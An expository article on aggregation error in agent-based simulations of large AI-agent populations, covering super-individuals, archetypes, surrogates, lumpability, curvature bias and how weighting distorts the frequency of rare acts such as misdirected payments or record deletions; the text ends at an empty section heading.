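# Aggregation error when representative instances stand in for large populations of AI agents

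## What does it mean to simulate many AI agents with a few representative ones?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of a population that computes what each agent does and how the agents interact. The agents can be fish, households, drivers or pieces of software. Epidemiologists use these models to follow an infection from person to person. In recent years researchers have also built them with large language models. The simulation gives the language model a description of a situation, the model returns a decision, and the simulation carries it out. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions, tools, memory and inputs. The most faithful simulation of a thousand AI agents runs a thousand instances that act, read one another's output and act again.

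Simulating every agent individually takes N × T calls to the language model if each of N agents needs a fresh decision at each of T steps. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, a method for shrinking such runs, simulated the opinions of ten million people over eight rounds. Querying every person in every round took 80 million calls and nine and a half days, even though each person only chose among five options. According to Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, simulating a society of a thousand agents once costs up to tens of dollars and takes tens of hours. Running it a hundred times, to see how often something unusual happens, would cost a hundred times as much. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, run time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one.

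Most modellers who want a large population simulate or query fewer agents and let each stand for many. The advertised size of a simulation can therefore be misleading. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion persona agents in its title, but a simulation on the platform runs one trial for each persona in a sampled cohort, and the trials share no state.

### The terms

An individual-level model gives every real agent its own simulated agent. Other models use representative instances, which are simulated agents whose behaviour stands for that of many real ones. The number of real agents that a simulated agent represents is its weight, which some papers call the scale factor. In *GEPOC ABM, Generic Population Concept* (2025), a population model developed for Austria, the scale factor σ is the number of real persons each simulated person represents, and it is usually 1.

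Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, set out the general form. Write s_i(t) for the state of agent i at time t, e(t) for the state of the environment and θ for the fixed parameters, such as how infectious a virus is. Then

s_i(t+1) = f( s_i(t), messages from i's neighbours, e(t), θ )

where f usually contains an element of chance. Hardly anyone wants to look at millions of separate states, so the modeller reads off some summary x(t) = h(s(t)), for example the number of people infected on each day. That summary is the observable. It can be a total, a peak, or the time of the first incident.

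Aggregation error is the difference in an observable between a grouped simulation and the individual-level model it replaces. Both involve chance, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each. The observable must also be stated, because a simulation can be accurate for one purpose and poor for another. In a test with 10,000 agents, Zheng and colleagues came very close to the distribution of answers in a full run. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is zero for identical distributions, was 0.014. Yet only 66% of the individual agents ended with the same answer as in the full run, so the simulation would suit a pollster but not someone who needed to know what a particular agent did.

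### Five ways to group a thousand agents

An imaginary firm runs 1,000 instances of one AI model to handle refund requests. The instances are divided into ten sets of 100, and those in a set share instructions. At each step, every instance receives one request and grants it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. On average, one request in 1,000 leads an instance to send money to the wrong account. An individual-level model makes 1,000 calls per step and produces about 300 refunds, with a standard deviation of about 14, and an average of one misdirected payment.

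The oldest remedy comes from ecology. DeAngelis, Scheffer and colleagues (1995), in *Super-individuals a simple solution for modeling large populations on an individual basis*, gave each simulated animal an extra variable, the number of real animals it represents. Applied to the firm, this method replaces the 1,000 instances with ten super-individuals of weight 100, and the simulation makes ten calls per step. The hundred instances within each super-individual no longer act independently, so when one super-individual grants a refund, a hundred refunds go out. The average stays at 300, but the total can now only be a multiple of 100, and its standard deviation rises to about 145. Misdirected payments occur in only one step in 100, a hundred at a time. The method is attractive because the modeller can reduce the weight towards 1, without changing the rest of the model, and see whether the results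 change.

Agents simulated as a group can still differ from one another. *Unraveling the Geography of Infection Spread* (2023) uses "super-agents" that travel as a group while each member keeps its own medical status. This works because the transmission rule depends only on how many agents are in each place and how many of them are infected.

Archetypes are another way to restore the independence. An archetype is a class of agents with the same listed traits. Chopra and colleagues, who built archetypes into a simulation framework called AgentTorch, ask the language model several times what someone with those traits would do and treat the share of "yes" replies as a probability. Every member of the class then makes its own random draw from that probability, so refunds again vary independently across instances. With ten archetypes and thirty queries for each, the firm's simulation needs 300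 calls, even for a million instances. The simulation leaves out anything not listed as a trait, including what an instance remembers and any peculiarity of the request it is handling. It also assigns probability zero to any act that never turned up in the queries, and 300 queries would miss the misdirected payment about three times in four. Chopra and colleagues used three queries per archetype in their main test, so each estimated probability could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is coarse for one class but less worrying for a total over many classes.

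With prototypes, one agent's actual reply is reused for other agents. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, cluster agents in a social network that have similar positions, opinions, resistance to persuasion and recent messages, then send one query per cluster. In the firm, the simulation might query 50 instances on the requests they face at this step and copy each reply to the 19 most similar instances. This preserves the language model's response to a real, current situation, which archetypes blur, but loses any difference between the prototype's reply and the one another instance would have given.

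How often a rare act appears in the simulation depends a good deal on the rule for copying replies from prototypes to instances, which has nothing to do with how the agents behave. If each instance copies the reply of a single prototype, one misdirected payment becomes twenty. Zheng and colleagues instead blend the replies of several nearby prototypes and carry the leading answer forward to the next round, so one odd reply among several ordinary ones will usually drop out.

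A surrogate replaces the language model for most or all of the run. The modeller collects some of the language model's decisions, fits a statistical model that needs less compute, and uses it to generate the decisions from then on. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, trained a small neural network on samples of how a language model changed its opinion in conversation, which let them simulate opinion spreading through a network of one billion agents. Itkin's surrogate for a household in an economic simulation has twelve parameters, six for whether the household works and six for how much it spends.

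This method keeps all thousand instances as separate agents, each with its own state and its own random draw, but they can produce only the outputs that the modeller chose. Itkin's households can only work or stay at home, and spend more or spend less. A refund surrogate with the outputs "grant" and "refuse" will never send money to the wrong account. Adding that error as a third output helps only if the training data contain enough examples of it, and 2,000 recorded decisions would contain about two.

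Finally, the firm could run 100 instances in full and multiply the results by ten. This resembles using a super-individual, whose weight acts inside the simulation, so that a hundred refunds drain the account together. Here, though, the modeller applies the weight only after the run. Each sampled instance keeps its whole behaviour, including memory and tools, but the hundred deal only with one another, so the simulation omits everything the other 900 would have done to them. That can change the social setting. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out that in a large population the same two agents may never meet again. Trust that rests on repeated dealings could flourish among a hundred agents and fail among many thousands.

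Chopra and colleagues compared two ways of using 300 queries per step to simulate the 8.4 million inhabitants of New York City. The first queried 300 simulated people individually and scaled up their output, giving each person a weight of 28,000. The second used the queries on archetypes for the full population. The mean squared error in forecasting COVID-19 infections was about 4,312 for the scaled sample and 95 for the archetypes. Hand-written rules applied to the full population, with no language model, had an error of 2,915, so in this test simulating a population of the right size mattered more for accuracy than querying agents individually.

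### Aggregation error and behavioural validity

There is a catch in those New York figures. They measure the distance from recorded infections, because an individual-level run with 8.4 million language-model agents was out of reach. They therefore mix two errors:

grouped result − reality = (grouped result − individual-level result) + (individual-level result − reality)

The first bracket is the aggregation error. The second concerns behavioural validity, meaning whether the simulated agents behave like the real ones. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe how this second error can grow. Flaws in a language model, such as invented facts or a bias towards agreeable answers, become flaws in each simulated person, then spread as the simulated people talk. The population can end up with patterns that look socially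 plausible but have little to do with what drives real people. They call this the micro-to-macro validity gap. More computing power would not close it, since it would remain even if every agent had a weight of 1.

The two brackets can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a good match with a real-world total is weak evidence that either is small. Taillandier and colleagues make the related point that quite different rules for individuals can produce the same aggregate pattern. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested a language model with increasingly complete profiles of people, measuring at each stage how well it predicted individuals and how well its combined predictions matched the real distribution. In 26% of the steps, the two measures moved in opposite directions. In one case, the model had been predicting too many people of one type and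 too few of another. Both errors shrank and the overall distribution improved, but the predictions for individuals got worse.

A low aggregation error can be a sign that the simulated agents are too alike. Taillandier and colleagues cite evidence that simulated people drift towards a generic, socially acceptable persona despite their different profiles. One agent can then represent a hundred with little error, because the agents have lost the differences the simulation was meant to capture.

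Zheng and colleagues separate the two errors by comparing their method with a full reference run, in which they query every agent at every step. This is the right comparison for aggregation error. They treat the full run as a computational target and don't claim that it resembles human opinion.

### Simulated people and deployed AI agents

Most of the tests so far have language models playing humans. A firm that wants to know what its own AI agents will do has a different and, in one respect, easier problem, because it can test instances with the same model, instructions and tools as the deployed agents. Those instances are a sample of the real population, whereas a language model playing a New Yorker only imitates one. This removes much of the validity problem, although the test customers and test websites are still artificial. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, simulates a market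 in which AI agents shop for consumers and other AI agents respond for businesses, and such agents could be deployed in much the same form.

The other agents in a population can also affect how an instance behaves. *Emergence World* (2026) ran populations of AI agents for long periods and found that agents with the same underlying model behaved differently in a mixed population than among copies of themselves. Five worlds with identical starting conditions ended in outcomes ranging from stable government to total collapse. Five is a small sample, but the result is reason to be wary of using an instance from one population to represent another.

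The effects of weighting seen in tests on simulated people carry over to AI agents. If one random draw decides for a hundred agents, the total varies more, and this is equally true of voters, fish and refund bots. The measured sizes of the errors carry over much less well, because they depend on how alike the agents are. Instances of one model share their training and may err together in ways that people do not, which could make a single representative better or worse depending on the act being simulated.

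Population size can also change the outcome in a way that no choice of weights can correct. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of AI agents that can deploy new instances or recruit existing systems. If the agents collaborate strongly enough, a large population grows while a small population of the same agents declines. This is a mathematical result, and real agents may not follow it. But if a hundred such agents would die out and a thousand would grow in number, a modeller who simulated the hundred and multiplied the result by ten would wrongly predict decline for the thousand.

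Still, grouping often works well. *GEPOC Parameters* (2025) ran the Austrian population model at one tenth of its size, multiplied the results by ten, and got population figures for the nine federal states that hardly differed from the full model's. The simulated Austrians do not interact, so the random differences between them largely average out. *The impact of social influence in Australian real-estate* (2020), a simulation of the Sydney housing market, gave similar results when each simulated household stood for 50, 100 or 200 real ones. Grouping can lose rare acts, however. If each household had stood for close to 1,000, purchases by overseas investors would have come to less than one simulated purchase and disappeared.

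## When does an average agent give the right totals?

The Austrian population model could shrink to a tenth of its size because its simulated people do not interact. That is one way of meeting a more general condition, which Page (2012), in *Aggregation in agent-based models of economies*, presents as a comparison of two routes. A modeller who wants tomorrow's total can move every agent forward by one step and then add them up. Or the modeller can add up the agents today and move the total forward, with a rule that uses nothing but the total. Aggregation is exact if both routes always arrive at the same number. With F for the rule that moves the agents, A for the grouping and H for the rule that moves the group, the condition is

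A( F(x) ) = H( A(x) )

for every state x that the population can be in.

Page gives an example in which an average agent gives the right totals. Each consumer's income rises by one unit per step, and consumer i spends a_i + b·x_i on some product, where x_i is income. With n consumers, total income rises by n per step, and total spending is b times total income plus a constant. The modeller doesn't need to know how income is distributed, because an extra unit of income changes spending by b whoever receives it.

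The condition can fail with only five agents. They sit in a circle, each choosing 0 or 1, and an agent switches only if both its neighbours have made the opposite choice. If two agents choose 1 and sit side by side, each has a neighbour who agrees with it, so nobody switches and the total stays at 2. If a single 0 sits between them, that agent switches to 1, both of the original 1s switch to 0, and the total falls to 1. The rule H would have to map a total of 2 to both 2 and 1, so no such rule exists. Page also shows a seven-by-seven board on which agents copy the majority of their four neighbours. From one starting pattern, the number choosing 1 rises from 22 to 28 out of 49, so the minority choice becomes the majority choice.

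A grouped model's accuracy also depends on the observable. If six agents in the circle start with alternating states of 0 and 1, all six switch at every step and the total stays at 3. A grouped model that returns 3 gets the total exactly right but misses every switch.

### Lumping

Mathematicians have long studied the same condition in Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. They call it lumpability. A sorting of the population's possible states into boxes is lumpable if, for any two boxes, the chance of jumping from the first to the second is the same from every state in the first.

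Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, applied this to a model of opinion in which a randomly chosen agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour. If any agent is equally likely to copy any other, the modeller needs only the number of agents holding an opinion. With three agents, removing one link makes that count insufficient. Suppose agents 2 and 3 are each linked to agent 1 but not to each other, and two of the three agents agree. If agent 1 is the dissenter, it can be won over through two links. If agent 2 is the dissenter, it has only one link, so unanimity at the next step is half as likely, even though the count is the same.

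Finer boxes can remove the error. Banisch and Lima considered two communities of 50 agents, with ties between the communities a hundredth as strong as ties within them. The population has 2^100 possible states. Counting the holders of an opinion separately in each community reduces these to 51 × 51 = 2,601 boxes and loses nothing. A single count over the whole population would lose a lot, because the time to consensus also depends on how the opinions are split between the communities. When 50 of the 100 agents hold each opinion, the divided population takes 9,437 steps on average to reach consensus if both communities start evenly split, and 11,921 if each is unanimous and they disagree with each other. A fully mixed population takes 6,880.

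This repair relies on symmetry, since agents within a community are interchangeable. A ring of agents has much less symmetry, so the method still needs about 2^N/N boxes for N agents, or more than 10^28 for a hundred agents. Approximate lumpability is a natural fallback, and *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) develops a version based on local symmetries.

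Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2012), in *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models*, showed that if the modeller groups the agents anyway, the total can acquire a long memory, so that its next value depends on its past values as well as its present one. In Page's circle, for example, a total of 2 doesn't reveal how the two agents are arranged. But if the total was also 2 one step earlier, they must be side by side, and the total will stay at 2 for good.

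### The bias from a curved response

An average agent can also fail when the agents have nothing to do with one another. Suppose each agent receives an input x_i, such as its workload, and reacts with f(x_i). Write m for the average input and d_i for agent i's distance from that average. Near m, any smooth response is roughly

f(x_i) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)·d_i + ½·f″(m)·d_i²

Now average this over the population. The distances d_i cancel out, and the average of d_i² is the variance of the inputs, s². So

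average of f(x_i) ≈ f(m) + ½·f″(m)·s²

A single agent that receives the average input m gives only f(m), which leaves out half the second derivative times the variance. This error is the curvature bias, often called the Jensen bias. The average agent's result is too low if the response curve bends upwards and too high if it bends downwards. If the response is a straight line, the second derivative is zero and there is no bias.

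The bias can be large. Say that an agent's chance of making a mistake is the square of its load, f(x) = x², and that 90 agents have a load of 0.1 while 10 have a load of 1.0. The average load is 0.19, so the average agent makes mistakes at a rate of 0.19² ≈ 0.036. The population's true rate is

(90 × 0.01 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.109

which is three times as high. The variance of the loads is 0.0729, half the second derivative is 1, and 0.0361 + 0.0729 = 0.109, so for this response the formula is exact. A population of a million agents with the same mix of loads would have the same bias.

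More representatives do not necessarily help either, because the error depends on how much variance remains inside the groups. If the modeller splits the hundred agents into ten groups, each with nine lightly loaded members and one heavily loaded member, every group has an average load of 0.19 and the answer is still 0.036. Two groups sorted by load give exactly 0.109.

Economists know this problem from their simplest models, which describe a whole economy by its total capital. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that households close to their borrowing limit spend a large share of any extra money, whereas wealthy ones save most of it. The effect of a stimulus therefore depends on who gets it, which total capital does not show.

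Tuning the average agent can make its output match the population's. In the example, multiplying its response by about 3.02 gives the right rate of 0.109. This works until the mix of loads changes. If the operator caps every load at 0.5, the true rate falls to 0.034, but the tuned agent gives 0.059.

Ishbulatov (2026), in *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, studies simulated markets in which traders differ in how strongly they react to news, and each trader's reaction levels off as the news gets bigger. The paper proves that a market of identical traders with the same average sensitivity always overreacts compared with the varied market. The gap grows with the variance of the sensitivities, and neither more data nor more computing power can remove it while the traders stay identical. If the shape of an individual's reaction is unknown, a varied population looks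 exactly like a uniform one with a differently shaped reaction, so two markets can match in every past observation and still respond differently when traders' sensitivity shifts. These results are theorems, and the paper reports no simulations to show how large the effect is in a realistic market.

### What the agents perceive

Itkin makes the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to language-model agents, with a theory of when a single average agent can stand in for a whole population of surrogates. This depends mainly on what each agent perceives. Itkin bounds the gap between Page's two routes by a sum of three terms, one each for interaction, memory and curvature. As Itkin acknowledges, this sum is a heuristic. The terms have no general derivation, and the size of the constant in front of them is unknown. The firmer results concern special cases.

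Start with a signal that everyone shares. Suppose that all the instances at the refund firm read the same dashboard, which shows the population's average state g. Each instance updates its own state x_i by

x_i(t+1) = a·x_i(t) + f( g(t) ) + noise_i(t)

Averaging over the instances gives

g(t+1) = a·g(t) + f( g(t) ) + average noise

This is a mean-field model, in which each agent responds only to the population average. The function f can be nonlinear without causing bias, because every agent puts the same number into it. The only error left is the average of the noise, which shrinks as 1/√N if the noise is independent across agents. Avoiding bias also requires each agent's own past state to enter linearly, through a·x_i, because differences between the agents' states would cause bias if that term were nonlinear.

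Now suppose the signal is common only within communities. Itkin divides the population into B equal communities and gives each a reading that is slightly wrong, with the same mistake for all its members. The average agent uses the correct reading. Each community's response is then off by some amount with variance v, and the population's error is the average of B such amounts. With a straight-line response, its expected size is

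√( 2v / (πB) )

and N does not appear in it. Five communities of a million agents leave the same error as five communities of a hundred. This is an error floor. Quadrupling the number of communities halves it, but adding agents to the existing ones does nothing. The modeller can remove it by using one average agent per community and giving each the reading that its community actually receives.

If the response is curved, the communities' deviations also have a non-zero mean, called the curvature bias, and the floor cannot fall below this bias however many communities there are. Itkin's formula for the floor includes the bias, but Itkin calls the formula exact only for an affine (straight-line) response, which has no curvature bias. For a curved response, the formula is therefore an approximation.

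Private signals are the limiting case in which every agent forms its own community. Each agent misreads the signal independently, so the random part of the error shrinks as √(v/N), while the curvature bias, b, stays where it is. The two are equal when

N* = v / b²

Itkin calls this population size the knee. The average agent becomes a better approximation as the population grows toward the knee, but further growth brings no improvement once the population is well above it.

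For agents whose loads are drawn at random in the proportions of the earlier example, v is about 0.088 and b is 0.0729, so the knee is at about 17 agents. Itkin also gives a shortcut, N* ≈ 4f′²/(f″²s²), which uses only the slope and curvature at the average input. Here it puts the knee at 2 agents, but it assumes that the inputs are close together, and loads of 0.1 and 1.0 are not. When a few agents' inputs are far from the rest, a modeller should calculate v and b from the whole response curve.

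An average agent is less reliable when agents respond to their own neighbours in a network, because the population average is no longer a sufficient description, as in Page's circle. The error depends on who is linked to whom, and it can grow with the population. Itkin checked this on epidemic models with known behaviour. The average-agent model was accurate when everyone mixed with everyone, but less accurate when each person had a limited number of contacts. Near the epidemic threshold, it failed on networks with a few very well-connected people, including a real Facebook network. The usual fix is to track linked pairs of agents, recording how often both, one or neither is infected.

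Memory causes a separate problem, because two populations with the same present average can have different pasts. To measure the effect of memory, Itkin showed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek controlled histories of interactions and asked for its updated attitude. The current interaction had a weight of 0.27, and past interactions together had 47% of that weight, nearly all of it in the most recent few. A simulation would therefore have to carry a short history for each agent or group, but not the entire record.

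### How a small error grows

These results concern one step. A simulation runs for many, and each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before. Suppose the grouped model adds an error of at most ε per step and multiplies any existing difference by at most L. After T steps, the error is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds 0.1. If L is 1, the errors add up and the bound reaches 0.5 after 50 steps. If L is 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is 11.6, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. But an average agent is a safer choice in a population that settles down after a disturbance than in one near a tipping point, where small differences grow.

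Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar bound for teams of AI agents that pass work from role to role. Each agent can introduce a mistake, and it can catch or miss one that it inherits. The gap between a finite team and the mean-field model is at most

1 / ( 2(1 − u)·√N )

where N is the number of agents in the smallest role and u is the largest probability, across the roles, that an agent adds no mistake of its own but misses an inherited one. In simulations with 250 to 64,000 agents per role, the error fell almost exactly as one over the square root of N, with fitted exponents of −0.506 and −0.495. The constant matters too: raising u from 0.368 to 0.960 makes the bound about sixteen times larger.

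The simulations contain no language models, and the proof requires agents to make and catch mistakes independently. Anand and Singh point out that copies of one model can share errors, in which case the proof no longer holds. In Itkin's terms, a thousand instances that all misread a message in the same way are a single community, so B is 1 and adding more of them would not average the mistake away.

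### Tests on fitted language-model responses

Itkin tested the theory on the household surrogate, which imitates a published economic simulation called EconAgent. The surrogate's two response curves, one for work and one for consumption, came from a DeepSeek model's decisions on EconAgent's prompts. Itkin then gave populations of households that followed these curves signals with the same average, either shared by all households, shared within communities, or private to each household.

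Itkin made five predictions for each curve:

- the error falls as one over the square root of N when everyone shares the signal;
- it does the same when signals are private;
- it stays flat as N grows when communities share a signal;
- that floor falls as one over the square root of the number of communities;
- a model with one average agent per community repairs it.

All five predictions held for consumption, where the response was close to a straight line, but two failed for work, where the response levelled off sharply. With private signals, the error stayed at 0.018 instead of shrinking as the number of households rose from 100 to 3,200. As the number of communities rose from 5 to 80, the floor fell by a factor of 1.93 instead of the predicted 4.

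Curvature explains both failures. Itkin afterwards calculated a curvature bias of 0.018 for the work response, which implies that the community floor should fall by a factor of about 2.0. The formula for the knee gives 29 households for work and about 25,000 for consumption. This fits the results, since by 3,200 households the work error had already stopped falling while the consumption error was still falling.

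This agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic, though. The test populations consisted of copies of the fitted curve, and the tests queried no language model as they ran. A large population of such copies has to converge to the average of the curve, which the formula computes. The tests do add evidence about how curved the responses of actual language models are.

Itkin repeated the exercise with thirteen sets of decisions from models made by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The three core predictions held on twelve of them: errors average out under a shared signal, communities leave an error floor, and a community-level model repairs it. On the set from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the repair helped but fell short of the twofold improvement Itkin had required. Whether private errors averaged out depended on the model. The curvature bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, and the knee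 from about 100,000 agents down to about 140. The figure of 140 comes from the same DeepSeek decisions for which the formula gave 29, so the knee is only a rough guide to scale.

Another reason for caution is that the work is a preprint by one independent researcher. Itkin describes the predictions as preregistered but committed each set to the project's repository together with its results, so readers cannot tell from the record which came first, as Itkin acknowledges. Every test also concerned a population-level quantity. An error of 0.018 is small for a response that runs from 0 to 1, but it would be 18 times the probability of an act that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

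### Sorting existing simulations

Itkin also classified several published simulations by what their agents perceive. AgentTorch, the framework that Chopra and colleagues used for New York, falls into two categories. A simulated resident decides whether to isolate using information that everyone shares, so averaging within archetypes is reasonable, and in Itkin's test the error shrank as the number of archetypes grew. But infection passes between particular people, and replacing the contact network with even mixing made the epidemic's peak too high. The main cause was clustering, meaning that a person's contacts are often in contact with one another, rather than a few people having very many contacts.

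In OASIS, a social-media simulation that can hold up to a million agents, whether an average agent gives the right totals depends on how posts are selected. One mode imitates Reddit and shows every agent the same ranking of popular posts, and there the average agent has almost no error. The other mode selects posts by interest, so each community sees its own feed, and adding users does not reduce the average agent's error. Itkin fitted the agents' response to 800 decisions by a DeepSeek model and found it symmetric, with no curvature bias, so the choice of feed was enough to cause the error.

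Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model characters, is a case of local interaction. In the original experiment, news of a party spread by word of mouth to 13 characters. In Itkin's reconstruction, it reached an average of 11.4 when each character had about six acquaintances, and all 25 when anyone could talk to anyone. The original network of acquaintances was not available, and the average ranged from about 7 to about 19 depending on how many acquaintances Itkin assumed. The reconstruction therefore supports the claim that letting anyone talk to anyone spreads the news too far, but the closeness of 11.4 to 13 is little evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

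In these exercises, Itkin fitted new responses and put them into simplified reconstructions instead of running the original simulations with their original models. The classification is therefore about how the simulations are designed. It is still useful, because a modeller can find out who sees which feed before running the simulation.

### Deployed agents and the text they read

Operators of AI agents can trace connections more easily than epidemiologists, who struggle to observe people's contacts, because the operator's own software determines which instances share a memory, a dashboard or a message channel. The operator can often tell from the design whether a signal is common to the fleet, common to a team or private.

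The response to that signal is harder to determine, because a language model reacts to a text, and the text may change as the population grows. Itkin tested this by having a model read a list of its peers' opinions and then pick one. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised a strong majority in lists of every length, but recognised a weak one less reliably as the list got longer. Itkin estimated that groups of more than about 900 such agents would fail to reach consensus. Reliability no longer declined with length when the prompt included a tally of the opinions. A response curve measured on a list of 50 messages may therefore be wrong for a list of 1,000, even if the agents and the balance of opinion are the same.

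The format of the information agents receive matters as well. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to gather in one place. At each of the two positive step sizes tested, agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini gathered in all six runs when the description was a short numerical summary and in none when it was a histogram. At the larger step size, agents using Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5 instead gathered in all six runs with each type of histogram and in none with the summary.

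The summary contained less information than the histograms, but the difference in presentation also mattered. Ezaki and colleagues also showed the OpenAI model 48 fixed states, each in two histogram versions with the same numbers but different labels. The probabilities of the three actions differed between versions by 0.29 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Repeated measurements with the same description differed by about 0.09. An average agent fitted to one format can't be trusted to represent instances that receive the same facts in another.

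Ezaki and colleagues then tried to replace the language model with fitted surrogates, one for each description. All three met the standard set for predicting the model's responses to new test inputs. But only the surrogate for the numerical summary had training data that adequately covered the situations that arise when agents interact. After revision, it improved the average predictions for new populations, though not for every outcome measured. The researchers stopped work on the two histogram surrogates before that stage. Operators therefore have a reason to take training inputs from the logs of agents working together, since tests on single instances may never produce the situations that arise in a whole population.

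## How does giving one simulated agent the weight of many hide rare acts?

A grouped simulation can match a population's average exactly and still misrepresent almost every day, especially when the act being studied is rare.

If a million AI agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly deleting a customer's records on any given day, there will be ten deletions a day on average. Assuming for now that the agents act independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so most days have between 7 and 13 deletions.

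Suppose 1,000 super-individuals of weight 1,000 replace the million agents. Each super-individual acts with the same probability as a single agent, 1 in 100,000, and when it acts, all the agents it stands for act too. The average is still ten deletions a day, because 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1,000 = 10. But the simulation never produces a day with ten deletions. On 99% of days no super-individual acts and there are no deletions, and on the other 1% there are at least 1,000.

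### Why a weight of w multiplies the variance by w

If N agents each act independently with probability p on a given day, each contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the daily total, so the total has variance Np(1−p). In the example, the variance is about 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.16.

With a weight of w there are N/w super-individuals, and each adds either 0 or w to the total. Multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², so the variance of the total is

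(N/w) · w² · p(1−p) = w · Np(1−p)

Giving each simulated agent the weight of w agents multiplies the variance of the number of rare acts by w and the standard deviation by √w. For w = 1,000, the standard deviation rises from 3.16 to 100. If each of N agents commits the act with probability p, the mean is still (N/w) · w · p = Np, so a modeller who checks only the average won't notice the problem.

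Physicists know this rule from simulations of gases. *DSMC* (2025), an overview of one such method, gives a typical case in which each simulated particle represents 300 molecules and the variance of the gas's velocity is 300 times too large. Physicists can allow for this known factor, and the remaining fluctuations are physically correct.

That correction would not fix the million-agent example. Shrinking every deviation from the mean by √1,000 does bring the standard deviation back to 3.16, but the corrected simulation then shows 9.7 deletions on 99 days out of 100 and 41 on the other. The pattern of daily counts is still wrong because on most days the simulation has no deletions to rescale.

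Cloud models have the same problem with droplet collisions. In *Super-Droplet Method for the Numerical Simulation of Clouds and Precipitation*, a merger of two simulated droplets represents several pairs of real droplets merging at once, so the outcome varies more than in a real cloud. Results in *Condensational and collisional growth of cloud droplets in a turbulent environment* (2018) suggest that such a model captures the randomness of collisions adequately when each simulated droplet represents few enough real ones.

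Common acts are affected much less. If each of the million agents grants a refund with probability 0.3, a weight of 1,000 raises the standard deviation of the refund count from about 460 to about 14,500, which is about 5% of the 300,000 refunds expected. The expected number of super-individuals that act, Np/w, is a useful check. It is 300 for the refunds and 0.01 for the deletions.

### What an operator would conclude

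Suppose the operator's response team can repair up to 50 deletions a day. The table shows what the operator would learn from simulations with different weights if deletions are equally likely at any time of day.

| Weight | Standard deviation | Days with no deletion | Average wait for the first deletion | Days with more than 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.005% | 2.4 hours | practically none |
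| 10 | 10 | 37% | 1 day | 0.06% |
| 100 | 32 | 90% | 10 days | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99% | 100 days | 1.0% |

The chance of at least one deletion in a day is 1 − (1−p)^(N/w). This is 99.995% in the individual-level model and 1% with a weight of 1,000. The average wait for the first deletion grows in proportion to the weight, from 2.4 hours to 100 days. A 30-day simulation at this weight would have a 74% chance of having no deletions, and the operator might well conclude that these agents don't delete records.

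The simulation may instead include one of the bad days. In the individual-level model, the chance of more than 50 deletions in a day is about 4 in 10^20. With a weight of 1,000, such days occur three or four times a year, and on each one the team can repair only 50 of at least 1,000 deletions. About 95% of all deletions go unrepaired, even though the average of ten a day is well within the team's capacity. The same simulation can therefore make the agents look safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on how long it runs and on luck.

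Reducing the weight to see whether the results change is good practice, but the table shows how it can mislead. The risk of an overloaded day disappears only when the weight falls well below the team's capacity. Reducing the weight from 1,000 to 100 makes an overloaded day almost ten times as likely, which might suggest that the true risk is higher still. The risk also jumps at the capacity itself. Raising the weight from 50 to 51 increases the share of overloaded days from 1.8% to 18%, because one super-individual is then enough to overload the team, instead of two acting on the same day.

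Weighting also saves no computing if the aim is to measure how often a rare act happens. Estimating the daily average with a standard error of one deletion takes ten simulated days in the individual-level model, or ten million agent decisions. The weighted model makes only 1,000 decisions per day, but its standard deviation is 100, so it has to run for 10,000 days, which also takes ten million decisions.

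Scaling up a small sample after the run hides rare acts in the same way. If each agent had a 1 in 28,000 chance of performing an act at each step, the act would occur about 300 times per step in the whole of New York, but it would appear in only about one step in a hundred in the sample that Chopra and colleagues scaled up.

### Letting the members of a block act separately

The problem arises when all the individuals that one simulated agent represents act together, and a modeller can avoid that. Parry and Evans (2008), in *A comparative analysis of parallel processing and super-individual methods*, faced this choice when they simulated the deaths of aphids. A death could reduce a super-individual's weight, or it could remove the super-individual and every aphid it represented. They chose the latter because it took the least computing, though they acknowledged that it was the least realistic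 option. They also warned that it might require a lower weight, since too many aphids would otherwise die at once.

In the million-agent example, the less drastic option is for each super-individual to draw at random how many of its thousand members act. The number is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1. The sum of these draws across all super-individuals has exactly the same distribution as the sum of a million separate draws, so the daily total is correct again.

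The first obstacle arises if the act changes the agent, because one member of the block then has a different history from the other 999, and the modeller has to split the block or ignore the difference. Parry and Evans avoided reducing the weights partly because it would have required constant updating. The second obstacle is specific to language models. In an aphid model, the modeller sets the probability of death, but a language model playing an agent returns a decision, so the modeller first has to estimate the probability behind it.

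### How small a probability can a few queries detect?

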